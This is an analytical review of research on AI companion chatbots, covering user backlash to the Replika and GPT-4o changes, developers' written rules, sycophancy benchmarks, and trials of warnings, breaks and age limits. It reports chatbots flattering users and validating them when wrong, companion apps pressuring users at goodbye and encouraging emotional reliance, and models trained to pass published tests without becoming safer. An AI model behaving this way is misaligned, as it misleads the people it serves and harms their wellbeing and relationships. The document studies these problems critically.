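A chatbot can harm people who are not addicted to it. Someone who talks to a companion until three every morning loses sleep whether or not they would feel withdrawal if they stopped. Researchers could measure such harms directly by tracking sleep, work and time with friends, without first deciding whether the habit is an addiction.

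## User reactions when a chatbot becomes less warm

Researchers have difficulty using surveys to separate a chatbot's effects from people's reasons for using it, but users do not choose when a company changes the product. If a chatbot becomes colder overnight, the change affects contented and lonely users alike, and researchers can compare what they wrote before and after. Such a natural experiment can show how people react to the loss, but not whether they were better off before it.

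Most of the research concerns two companies. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play without warning after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which many users found cold. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. After protests, OpenAI restored it within days for paying users, then retired it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

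### Posts before and after

Julian De Freitas and his colleagues analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, as Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues*. They compared posts from the 30 days before each company changed its chatbot with posts from the 30 days after. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Users of both said their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% on Replika's forums and 15% on ChatGPT's also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

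These percentages are shares of posts, so they can change when different people post. Suppose a forum gets 100 posts a day, 20 of them negative. If those posts continue as before and newcomers who only want to complain add 20 more, 40 of 120 posts are negative, or 33%. The ChatGPT figure could therefore have risen as it did without any regular poster becoming unhappier. There was some influx after GPT-5's release. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main ChatGPT forum averaged 700 posts a day in the following week, compared with 125 over three years.

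The larger rise for Replika is unsurprising, since the app was sold for intimacy. Replika's change was also simpler because it removed only one feature. The move to GPT-5 changed ChatGPT's tone, abilities and choice of models all at once, so a loss of warmth cannot explain every complaint.

Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) looked for the same reaction more widely in *Disrupted Companionship*. They listed 30 changes on 19 platforms that people used for companionship, and had enough Reddit data to analyse 19 of the changes. To account for general trends, they also tracked forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. Language suggesting anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts increased immediately after the changes. Several kinds of distress rose more when a company removed something people used to maintain their relationship with the chatbot, or gave them no help with the transition.

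The study by Do and colleagues included changes that cut off access to a companion altogether, but included other changes only if they had provoked documented complaints. Its results therefore describe changes that went badly, and an ordinary update may upset hardly anyone. The software used to detect distress from word patterns may also have mistaken some talk of a companion's "death" for talk of suicide.

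### What the protesters said they had lost

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English #Keep4o posts from 381 X accounts, dated August 6 to 14, 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work, and 6% did both. Most of the posts fit none of Lai's categories. One user wrote of a companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". Another, who had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business, called losing it without notice a huge blow.

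Lai also examined why individual disappointment became a campaign. Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 28% made demands about rights or consent, compared with 15% of other posts. They were not reliably more likely to express grief. The difference in demands came mainly from 31 posts with words such as "forced", about half of which made such demands. Someone who writes that a change was forced on them is already complaining about consent, so the link is partly due to word choice.

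Wu followed the campaign until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages, of which 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Attachment, in the form of trust or an ongoing relationship, was the most common reason, but only 37% of these posts cited it. Posts also cited the model's style or the quality of its replies (31%), users' rights (29%) and the lack of an equivalent (28%). A post could count under two of these reasons.

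Dai and colleagues counted 1,332 complaints about GPT-5 on the ChatGPT forum in the week after its release. At least 406 of them, or 30.5%, involved emotional use, such as companionship or support. By contrast, the researchers cite an industry estimate that emotional use makes up only 1.8% of ChatGPT usage. The first figure is a share of complaints, while the second is a share of use. If someone asks ChatGPT 49 questions about cooking and one about a divorce, only 2% of their questions are emotional, but the conversation about the divorce may be what they would miss. Boles cites a poll that found 27% of Americans used chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice or social connection.

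People who use chatbots for companionship also seem more sensitive to updates than people who use them for therapy. Over the three years, 6.6% of posts about companionship contained complaints about a recent decline in quality, compared with 1.0% of posts about therapy and 3.0% of all posts.

Counting posts cannot show how many users were upset, because these posters may differ a great deal from ChatGPT's other users. The 61,846 posts in Wu's dataset came from 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten each, and the hashtag itself was a demand to keep GPT-4o. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) found a difference by language, with expressions of attachment in 78% of Japanese posts and 38% of English ones during the first 48 hours, though its sample had only 150 posts. People who were content with GPT-5 had little reason to post,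 and some who missed GPT-4o may have been too embarrassed to admit it.

### Whether the newer models had less empathy

Many protesters said that OpenAI's newer models had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this by sending identical scripted messages to three OpenAI models. The 14 scenarios included grief, loneliness and self-harm. Each model went through every scenario five times, in conversations of ten turns, and an automated judge scored the 2,100 replies out of 10.

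| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. The newer models were better at recognising danger but more willing to give advice that should come from a professional. In one scenario, where a 17-year-old disclosed a history of self-harm, GPT-4o averaged 3.6 for recognising the crisis in its second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8.

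This is useful evidence about safety but a weak test of what users missed. The researchers told all three models to be warm, which could have hidden a difference in their usual manner. GPT-5-mini is also smaller than the full GPT-5. They used GPT-4o through OpenAI's service for developers, where, according to Wu, the newest fixed version dates from November 2024, so they may have tested an older GPT-4o than the one ChatGPT's users lost. They have not yet checked the judge's scores against human experts' scores, and Michael Keeman founded the company that runs the judge.

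Users may also have noticed a real change but misidentified it, since some of what protesters remembered as empathy may have been agreement. GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o in OpenAI's own tests. In the experiment that let people choose among three chatbots, those who picked the sycophantic one tended to say it understood them best.

### Users who want less flattery

Other users had wanted ChatGPT to flatter them less. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* draws on 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. One user described screaming inside whenever a reply opened by praising the question. Another deliberately gave ChatGPT bad startup ideas and found that it endorsed them all. To get franker answers, people told ChatGPT to adopt a different persona or compared its replies with other chatbots' replies.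 One user complained that GPT-5 "agrees with everything" during the same months that others were calling it cold.

The study also found that people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often sought affirmation. But some people who turn to chatbots for support want less affirmation. *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* surveyed people who had lost access to Ash, a mental-health chatbot. In 62 of 272 coded responses, they described general-purpose chatbots as inferior substitutes, for reasons that included the chatbots' poor memory and tendency to validate users instead of challenging them.

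### Personality settings and warmer models

OpenAI responded to the protests by making its next models warmer and giving users more control over their tone. In its notice of GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model for "a subset of Plus and Pro users", paying customers who wanted more time to adapt and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". OpenAI wrote that their feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users can now choose a base style, such as Friendly, and adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds.

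Paying customers complained and OpenAI changed its models, which is good evidence that commercial pressure can make a chatbot warmer. Nick Turley's "Code Orange" message of October 2025 also supports this. But none of these studies measured whether the protesters cancelled their subscriptions, so they don't show whether OpenAI lost customers over the colder model. Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about switching to an alternative.

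With personality settings, one group's taste need not become everyone's default. But the settings are safe only if a model can become warmer without becoming more sycophantic, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that even instructing a model to be warm could make it less accurate. OpenAI could address this by publishing a sycophancy score for each style.

OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o partly by noting that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates that this was about 100,000 people, based on 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of its more than 900 million weekly users, the number was about 900,000.

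Most users could not have chosen GPT-4o. Only paying subscribers had the menu for selecting a model, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). OpenAI had about 50 million subscribers at the time, not counting business plans, or roughly one user in 18. If OpenAI's published figure of 0.1% included free users, about 1.8% of subscribers, still a small minority, were choosing GPT-4o on a given day.

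Even among subscribers, daily use is an imperfect measure of preference, because they had to select GPT-4o in place of the default. Since September 2025, ChatGPT had also been able to switch models during sensitive or emotional conversations, regardless of which one the user had selected, so people who wanted GPT-4o for those conversations had less reason to select it. OpenAI could have measured GPT-4o's appeal better by giving a random sample of free users the same menu for a few weeks.

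### The case for choice and notice

The protesters' argument about autonomy holds even if GPT-4o was bad for some of them. OpenAI shaped the model's manner, charged for access to it, and let people build relationships and working habits around it for more than a year. It then removed the model in a day, after asking it to write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch demonstration. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote. Adults choose their friends and therapists, sometimes badly, and OpenAI defends its plans for adult content on the principle of treating adults like adults. Switching models mid-conversation is even harder to reconcile with that principle, because it overrides a choice the user has already made.

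OpenAI could also have kept the model running. After retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it left versions of the model available to developers, and some users set up their own replacements with them. According to Wu, however, OpenAI removed the version closest to the one in ChatGPT from the developer service four days later.

Giving notice costs a company much less than running an old model forever. Do and colleagues judged that companies had failed to give adequate notice of 20 of the 30 changes and offered no practical help with 22. They cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a warning before the end of an immersive AI interaction reduced feelings of loss, particularly among people who were more attached. Companies can also let people export their conversations, as Inflection did for users of its chatbot Pi, or keep the old model available alongside the new one for a while. One #Keep4o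 poster wished only for a chance to say goodbye to a companion called Hugh. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that no platform had deliberately designed how such relationships should end.

The case for permanent access is weaker. GPT-4o was more sycophantic than its successor and, in Keeman and Keeman's test, worse at recognising a crisis. The people most at risk from those faults may be the least able to notice them. Using the model may also have partly created a user's wish to keep it, a problem Carroll and colleagues identified with preferences that a system can change. Naito warns that attachment makes later safety changes politically and commercially difficult, so a company that waits too long may find a harmful model hard to withdraw. A serious danger can also justify changing a chatbot without notice, although Replika's change affected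 adults far beyond Italy.

OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement two weeks ahead and had warmer models ready, but #Keep4o posts still peaked around the retirement in February 2026. The notice may have softened the loss for some people and given others time to organise. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that GPT-5.1, one of the warmer replacements, was retired on March 11, 26 days after GPT-4o.

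Anyone who had moved a companion to GPT-5.1 therefore had to move it again. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes how people try to preserve a companion through such updates by writing instructions for its behavior or moving it to another company's platform. This can work for someone who thinks of the companion as a personality they can describe, but not for the user who believed Rui existed only in GPT-4o.

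## Developers' written rules and outside checks on them

Users who found ChatGPT too cold or too flattering were judging it by their own taste, but they could also have judged it by OpenAI's published rules, the Model Spec. OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since 2024, and an update on August 18, 2026 clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises. In January 2026, Anthropic published a comparable document for Claude, which it calls a constitution.

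### Which rules a developer can switch off

The October 27 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives each rule a level of authority. Nobody can override a root-level rule, not even OpenAI through the hidden messages it sends a model. Those hidden messages rank next, followed by instructions from outside developers who build on OpenAI's models, and then users' requests. Guidelines rank last and give way to context. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly accepted some swearing.

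OpenAI's rule against sycophancy predates the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Under the text reproduced by Georgetown Law, the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". The facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and someone who asks for a critique of their work should get constructive criticism. However, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists avoiding sycophancy among the defaults that users and developers can change, so a company building a companion app on an OpenAI model may be able to instruct the model to flatter users.

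That company could not switch off "Respect real-world ties", a root-level section that OpenAI added in October 2025. The section discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance, even if the user sees the assistant as a companion. It can apply to the same reply as the rule on flattery. If a user complains about her sister and a character calls the sister impossible, the reply flatters the user and might also drive the sisters apart. The developer can allow the flattery but not the damage to the relationship.

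OpenAI announced separate principles for 13- to 17-year-olds in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). Among other things, models should make clear to teenagers that AI cannot replace real-world care.

| OpenAI's rule | In place since | Can users or developers override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid sycophancy | April 2025 or earlier | Yes |
| Do not pursue revenue for OpenAI | September 2025 | No |
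| Respect real-world ties | October 2025 | No |
| Extra protections for teenagers | December 2025 | No |

### Rules for models and rules for managers

In the revenue rule's example, a user on the free plan who is short of money wonders whether to upgrade for quick coding hints and help with emails. The model should compare the plans and mention that the free one may be enough. Urging the user to upgrade would break the rule.

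In March 2026 OpenAI described this section of its Model Spec as a commitment to optimise responses for users' benefit and "not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". This comes closer than OpenAI's other rules to binding the company's own metrics, because it concerns what OpenAI trains for as well as what the model does. But OpenAI judges which time is beneficial. The commitment also applies only to responses. OpenAI says the Model Spec describes "the model, not the entire product", so it doesn't cover notifications or launch decisions.

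Even if every model follows the rules on its own goals, managers can still choose the version with the best retention, including one that flatters users more. OpenAI launched the flattering HH version of GPT-4o despite its rule against sycophancy. Greg Brockman's memo making revenue OpenAI's main metric need not conflict with the Model Spec, as long as staff don't raise revenue by tuning ChatGPT's replies.

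Anthropic's constitution addresses engagement more directly. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship is good for them and not out of compulsion. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn to write it. This resembles the standard in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where only the reflective self's wishes count. Anthropic also says Claude should not value the company's commercial success for its own sake. Like most of OpenAI's rules, these concern the model's conduct and motives and do not limit which usage figures managers may pursue.

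Other companies' documents have a narrower purpose. Meta's leaked content standards defined for staff which replies were acceptable. They did not set a goal for the characters, and the people training the characters chose engagement. In May 2025 xAI began publishing the system prompts for its chatbot Grok, but these do not show what the company rewarded in training.

### OpenAI's tests of its own models

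OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measures the gap using 596 short test conversations covering 225 parts of the document. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, using the Model Spec and a note on what would count as compliance. A reply passed if its median score was 6 or 7.

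GPT-4o passed 72% of the tests, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The two GPT-5 models differ by about 12 tests, which could easily be chance, but their lead over GPT-4o is too large for that. GPT-5 Thinking also did the grading and may have favoured its own style.

These figures are a weak measure of flattery. Each part of the Model Spec has fewer than three tests on average, and all tests count equally, however harmful a failure would be. Guo and Wolfe also caution that the tests use simple, everyday requests, and they plan to add longer conversations. Many of the crises that reporters and lawyers have documented developed over weeks of chat.

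OpenAI tests longer conversations separately. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), its system card for two new ChatGPT models, describes tests in which a simulated user tries to draw out bad replies and adapts to what the model writes. The score is the share of replies that comply with OpenAI's policies on emotional reliance, mental health or self-harm.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger of the two models, did about as well as its predecessor on emotional reliance and mental health but significantly worse on self-harm. OpenAI launched it, noting that undesirable replies had not increased in online experiments, and promised to investigate why the results differed. Both results could be accurate, because OpenAI builds the simulations around cases that its models have handled badly, and such cases may be too rare to affect the results of online experiments. The experiments are more reassuring if they included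 many conversations about self-harm.

Counting replies also doesn't show how the bad ones are distributed. Twenty conversations with twenty replies each would score 95% if every conversation contained one bad reply, or if one conversation were bad throughout and the rest were faultless. A user in crisis is in much more danger from a conversation that is bad throughout than from one with a single bad reply.

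### Benchmarks from outside the companies

Outside researchers have written benchmarks, standard tests that anyone can run on a model. *DarkBench* (2025) uses 660 prompts to test for six kinds of manipulative behaviour, with other language models as judges. One of these, user retention, covers attempts to befriend the user, especially untruthful ones. Across 14 models, the judges found some manipulative behaviour in 48% of cases but sycophancy in only 13%. A low sycophancy score therefore doesn't rule out attempts to retain users.

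*INTIMA* (2025), from the AI company Hugging Face, focuses on attachment. Its 368 prompts imitate messages people write to AI companions, and judges decide whether each reply encourages companionship, maintains a boundary or does neither. All the models tested encouraged companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries. *HumaneBench* (2025) runs each of its scenarios under different instructions. Most models became harmful when told to disregard users' wellbeing, which matters for companion apps because the apps' developers write the instructions.

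The models in these three studies are now old, so the scores say little about current products.

*ELEPHANT*, by Myra Cheng and colleagues, tests for what they call social sycophancy. Judges mark whether a reply validates the user's feelings, gives advice indirectly or accepts the user's framing of the problem. The researchers then compare the results with human replies. Some of the test questions are Reddit posts whose top comment blames the poster, much like those in the team's study of 11 models.

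### Whether these tests penalise tact

In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (September 2026), Isley, Gaebler and colleagues argued that such tests can mistake tact for flattery. Psychologists call speech receptive when it shows willingness to engage with an opposing view. Receptive speakers acknowledge the other person's perspective, hedge their claims and emphasise points of agreement. Earlier research linked receptive speech to greater persuasiveness and less escalation of conflict. "I can see why you were hurt, but you owe him an apology" is receptive and still tells the person they were wrong, but a test for validation might count it as sycophantic.

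The researchers combined *ELEPHANT*'s three marks with one for positive tone, so a reply could score from 0 to 4. Among replies that blamed the poster, more receptive ones tended to have higher sycophancy scores (a correlation of 0.64). To test whether receptiveness itself raised the scores, the researchers asked GPT-5.6 Terra to reword the human comments more receptively without changing the verdict. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the sycophancy scores rose sharply.

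They then asked 200 people to compare original replies with reworded ones that still blamed the poster. Rewording raised the rated quality of human comments by 1.50 points on a seven-point scale, and that of chatbots' replies by 0.13. Participants also thought the poster would be more likely to listen to the reworded replies. The preference for reworded human comments was just as clear among people who agreed the poster was in the wrong, so sympathy for the poster does not explain it.

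The rewording experiment is good evidence that tact affects these scores, but it is less clear that more tact would help chatbot users. The participants were onlookers guessing how a stranger would react, and people's preference for the more pleasant reply has misled developers before. The gain for chatbots was also small, probably because their replies were already more receptive than the human ones. Softening them further could make users more likely to miss the criticism.

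To check whether a model's verdict changes when the user is involved, Isley and colleagues propose describing the same dispute to it twice, once in the user's own words and once neutrally in the third person, and comparing how much blame the user gets. A score of 0.5 means that the user's involvement makes no difference on average, and a higher score means that the model is more lenient towards the user. For example, a model would score 0.56 if 80 of 100 verdicts were the same, 16 were milder towards the user and 4 were harsher. Llama 4 Scout, an open model from 2025, scored 0.56, while GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50.

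A model that excused everybody would also score 0.5, so the measure cannot replace a comparison with human judgment. But human judgment is not a fixed standard either, since participants disagreed 27% of the time even when Reddit's top comment and the chatbot both blamed the poster. The objection about tact applies less to Cheng and colleagues' study of 11 models, because it measured whether a model approved of the user's actions, not how gently it replied.

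The researchers also tried to make two models more receptive. The table shows how lenient the models were towards the user under each method.

| Model | No change | Told to be receptive | Wrote a reply, then reworded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Telling the models to be receptive also made them side with the user more often, much as Ibrahim and colleagues found for warmth. When the models wrote a reply first and then reworded it, their verdicts hardly changed, but the replies became much more receptive. A company that offers a "friendly" setting could use the same method, though it would have to generate each reply twice.

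### What outsiders cannot see

Benchmarks test a chatbot's replies, but outsiders can't learn from them why a company trained or launched that version. Suppose two chatbots get the same sycophancy score. One company rejected a version with better retention because it flattered people, while the other never tested for flattery and got its score by luck. Their next updates carry very different risks, but outsiders could see this only from the companies' reward signals, A/B results and launch criteria.

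Georgetown Law's brief on the GPT-4o incident, written by four former US government technologists, lists much of what remained undisclosed. The technologists ask how the April update scored on OpenAI's own safety measures compared with earlier models, and what internal reports of over-agreeable behaviour existed. They also ask how OpenAI informed affected users, after the rollback, that ChatGPT had been giving them replies that could fuel anger or encourage impulsive actions, since someone could have acted on such a reply and never seen the public apology.

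Some of this information has come out through Meta's research papers, New Mexico's lawsuit and OpenAI employees' interviews with reporters, but regulators can demand it more systematically. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement, approve characters and test for harm. The FTC can use such orders to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

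The public may learn little from the answers for some time. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and did not publish a report until September 2024. The law also forbids it to publish trade secrets, so the details most relevant to a chatbot's training may not be released.

Routine reporting duties reveal less about a product's goals. A law that California passed in October 2025 requires companion chatbot operators to report each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services, but not their retention targets. Stock market rules could reveal more if OpenAI goes public as planned. In 2020 guidance, the US Securities and Exchange Commission said that a company reporting a metric such as daily users should define it and explain how managers use it. That would help outsiders see what the company is aiming for, though not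 how the goal affected any particular launch.

The European Union's Digital Services Act offers a model for wider access. It requires the largest online platforms to undergo yearly independent audits and give approved researchers data for studying risks to society. Legislators wrote it for platforms and search engines, so it covers chatbots only to the extent that they count as one or the other.

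### The costs of opening the records

Companies can reasonably object that disclosure would help their competitors. The objection is strongest for reward signals, since their exact weights are part of how a model is trained. OpenAI already withholds its reasoning models' full working notes from users, partly for competitive reasons. Launch criteria would reveal much less. A company could show an auditor which version in each A/B test had better retention, which was less sycophantic and which it launched. If the version with better retention was also the more sycophantic one in 20 tests, and the company launched that version in 18 of them, the auditor would learn the company's priorities without seeing a reward weight or a conversation.

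Studying harm to users requires access to their conversations, which are often intensely private. Researchers can ask people to donate them, but only about a fifth of the Character.AI users in Zhang and colleagues' survey did so, and they may differ from those who refused. Auditors could instead run their software inside a company's systems and release only totals, as OpenAI did in its study of emotional cues with MIT. They would need assurance that the company had not chosen a flattering sample.

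Developers can also train a model to do better on a published test without making it much safer, as happened in Williams and colleagues' experiments. Auditors can keep their prompts secret and replace them regularly, though this makes it harder to compare scores across years.

They can also correct for a known way of inflating a score. Longer replies tend to earn more points on OpenAI's HealthBench tests of medical answers, so in the version for clinicians OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. This reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 56.6 to 54.0. A sycophancy test could similarly adjust for receptiveness, but receptiveness is harder to measure than length. The automated measure that Isley and colleagues built correlates at only 0.48 with human ratings.

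## Trials of warnings, breaks, limits and new training goals

Companies and lawmakers can try to protect users from a chatbot's flattery by warning them, limiting how long they chat, changing how the chatbot converses or changing what its training rewards. Researchers have tested warnings in a large experiment, but companies have adopted most of the other remedies without publishing a trial.

### Warning labels

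A warning is the cheapest remedy because the company doesn't have to change the model. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as justified. One group saw no label. The others saw a banner throughout the chat. Some were told that the chatbot was AI, and some that it might also "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The rest were told both of these and that such validation harms relationships and wellbeing.

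The plain AI label made no detectable difference. The table shows the effects of the other two, in standard deviations, compared with no label.

| Outcome | Warning about validation | Warning about validation and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of returning | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief in being right | −0.08 (not reliable) | −0.09 (not reliable) |
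| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 (not reliable) | −0.01 (not reliable) |

People thought less of the chatbot but were about as influenced by it. The experiment does not rule out a modest benefit, since the margins of error for people's belief that they were right include reductions of about 0.2. The researchers suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood, which the labels did not change. They also cite a study by Marvel and Ju in which warnings did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots cause in political discussions.

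A company that adds such a label may therefore lose some return visits without protecting its users much. Lawmakers have mostly proposed the plain disclosure, which had the least effect.

A warning about a particular reply might work better than a permanent banner. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested a browser extension that sends each exchange to a second language model, normally from a different company. If that model detects any of 14 problems, such as flattery or overconfidence, a small flag appears under the reply. Nearly all of the 45 people who used it for two weeks said they had become more aware of the risks. The researchers found no clear change in behaviour, but with so few people they could easily have missed a small effect. One participant reported putting less emotion into prompts after noticing how often the chatbot flattered. The extension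 also shares private conversations with another model.

### Breaks and parental controls

ChatGPT's break reminders encourage people to pause during long sessions but don't require it. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) announced more frequent reminders for teenagers. OpenAI has not published figures on how many people stop when they see a reminder, or how soon they come back. It could find out by withholding the reminders from a random group of users.

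The best evidence on breaks concerns much longer ones. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, people who had given up AI for two weeks were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the comparison group two weeks after the break ended. The groups did not differ in mood or general wellbeing, and only 442 of the 625 participants answered that last survey. People taking the break also had much stronger encouragement than a reminder provides. The researchers blocked AI websites in their browsers and paid them $80 for complying, yet 19% of those who finished the two weeks had broken the rules.

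In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that let a parent set quiet hours, turn off voice mode and receive alerts about signs of self-harm. The teenager must first accept an invitation and can later unlink the accounts, though the parent is notified. The controls also depend on parents knowing that their child uses AI. Galissaire (2026, *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*) reports a French survey in which 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, while parents' answers suggested 26%. OpenAI has not published how many families use its controls.

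OpenAI uses age prediction to identify teenagers who don't give their real age. A model estimates whether someone is under 18 from signs such as the topics they discuss and the times they are active, and if so, ChatGPT switches them to its teen settings. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested these settings before and after OpenAI expanded them in August 2026. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) reports that testers sent about 1,000 messages over a week from accounts registered to adults. ChatGPT never switched them to the teen settings, even though they mentioned puberty and middle-school homework and eventually said they were 13.

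Parental alerts were also unreliable. Testers received four on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations but none on new accounts, even after an hour of conversation about self-harm. OpenAI told ABC News that most of the testing may have finished before the controls were fully active (*Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). Fowler acknowledges that activation can take several hours but says alerts also failed well after that. This dispute does not affect the age-prediction result, which came from accounts not linked to a parent. Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates.

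These tests show that some safeguards are easy to bypass, but not how often real teenagers bypass them or whether the safeguards help those who don't.

### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI went much further, announcing in October 2025 that under-18s would lose access to open-ended chats with its characters by November 25. It offered them videos and stories with characters instead. Before the cutoff, it limited their chats to two hours a day and planned to reduce that limit gradually, according to Fortune (2025). To identify minors, it planned to analyse users' behaviour and use outside verification services, with facial recognition and identity documents as a last resort.

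The company expected to lose users. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said it had already lost much of its under-18 user base because of earlier measures, including filtered characters and notifications about time spent, according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*. This is rare evidence from a company that its own safeguards reduced use. However, Anand gave no figures, and the company introduced several measures together, so nobody can tell which one led teenagers to leave.

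Character.AI's bankruptcy followed a year later, and *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) says the platform will close if no suitable buyer appears. The ban was probably not the only cause. *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* reports that fewer than 10% of the app's roughly 20 million monthly users had given an age under 18, although other minors may have lied about their age. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company was also using up large amounts of cash.

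Some minors probably kept chatting. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes the app's age restrictions as weakly enforced and easy to avoid with a false birth date, but offers only anecdotal evidence that young people still get in. Stricter checks also have drawbacks. One user in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion apps, left a platform that asked for face verification because they feared being hacked and identified. Other users objected that restrictions aimed at sexual content had also taken away comfort and creative writing.

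People who leave one app may move to another. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romances with chatbots, found that complaints about tighter restrictions often came with requests for less restrictive alternatives. No published study has followed the teenagers who lost access to Character.AI to see whether they slept more, saw friends more or found another companion.

### Conversations that are easy to leave

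A chatbot can also limit people's reliance on it by accepting a goodbye, encouraging them to talk to friends or declining to act as a partner. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of the wellness app Flourish, which gave no manipulative replies to goodbyes in the audit of companion apps. Participants used the app on an average of 3.5 days a week, although the study required only two. It slightly increased feelings of calm and protected people from a small decline in wellbeing seen in the control group, with an effect of 0.04 standard deviations in each case. It did not reduce negative feelings.

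Frequent use is therefore possible without an app that pressures people to stay when they say goodbye, but the trial compared having the app with not having it. Testing the effect of the goodbyes would require two versions of Flourish that differed only in how they responded to one. The reported standard deviation of 3.46 days is also almost the largest possible for a seven-day week, so unless that figure is an error, nearly everyone used the app either every day or not at all, and few people's use was close to the average.

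The farewell experiments and the British trial of colder and friendlier chatbots come closest to testing these designs. A neutral goodbye shortened chats by less than a minute and a half, and the colder chatbots were less engaging but no worse for emotional health. Neither study measured whether people later came back on their own.

A company could also stop rewarding long conversations while still caring about return visits. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), a study of Ash by its developers, found that improvement was unrelated to the number of messages people sent but more closely tied to returning regularly. Here too, though, people may return partly because they are improving.

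### Training a model for what happens later

Warnings and limits don't change the training reward, so a company may add them and still train the model for approval. *Position* argues that companies should offer at least one mode trained and evaluated for long-term wellbeing. Users would opt in to this mode and could ask the chatbot to act as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them.

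Suppose someone asks every few days whether a person who rarely texts back is interested. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer each time, but over two months it can keep the user from facing the truth. *Position* proposes three ways to train against this:

- Score each reply for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty. This is the cheapest method, but researchers would first have to show that the features predict real outcomes.
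- Train a second model to predict how a conversation will turn out, and use its predictions as the reward.
- Ask users weeks later whether they regret what they did, and favour the kinds of conversation that led to less regret. This is the most direct method and the most expensive.

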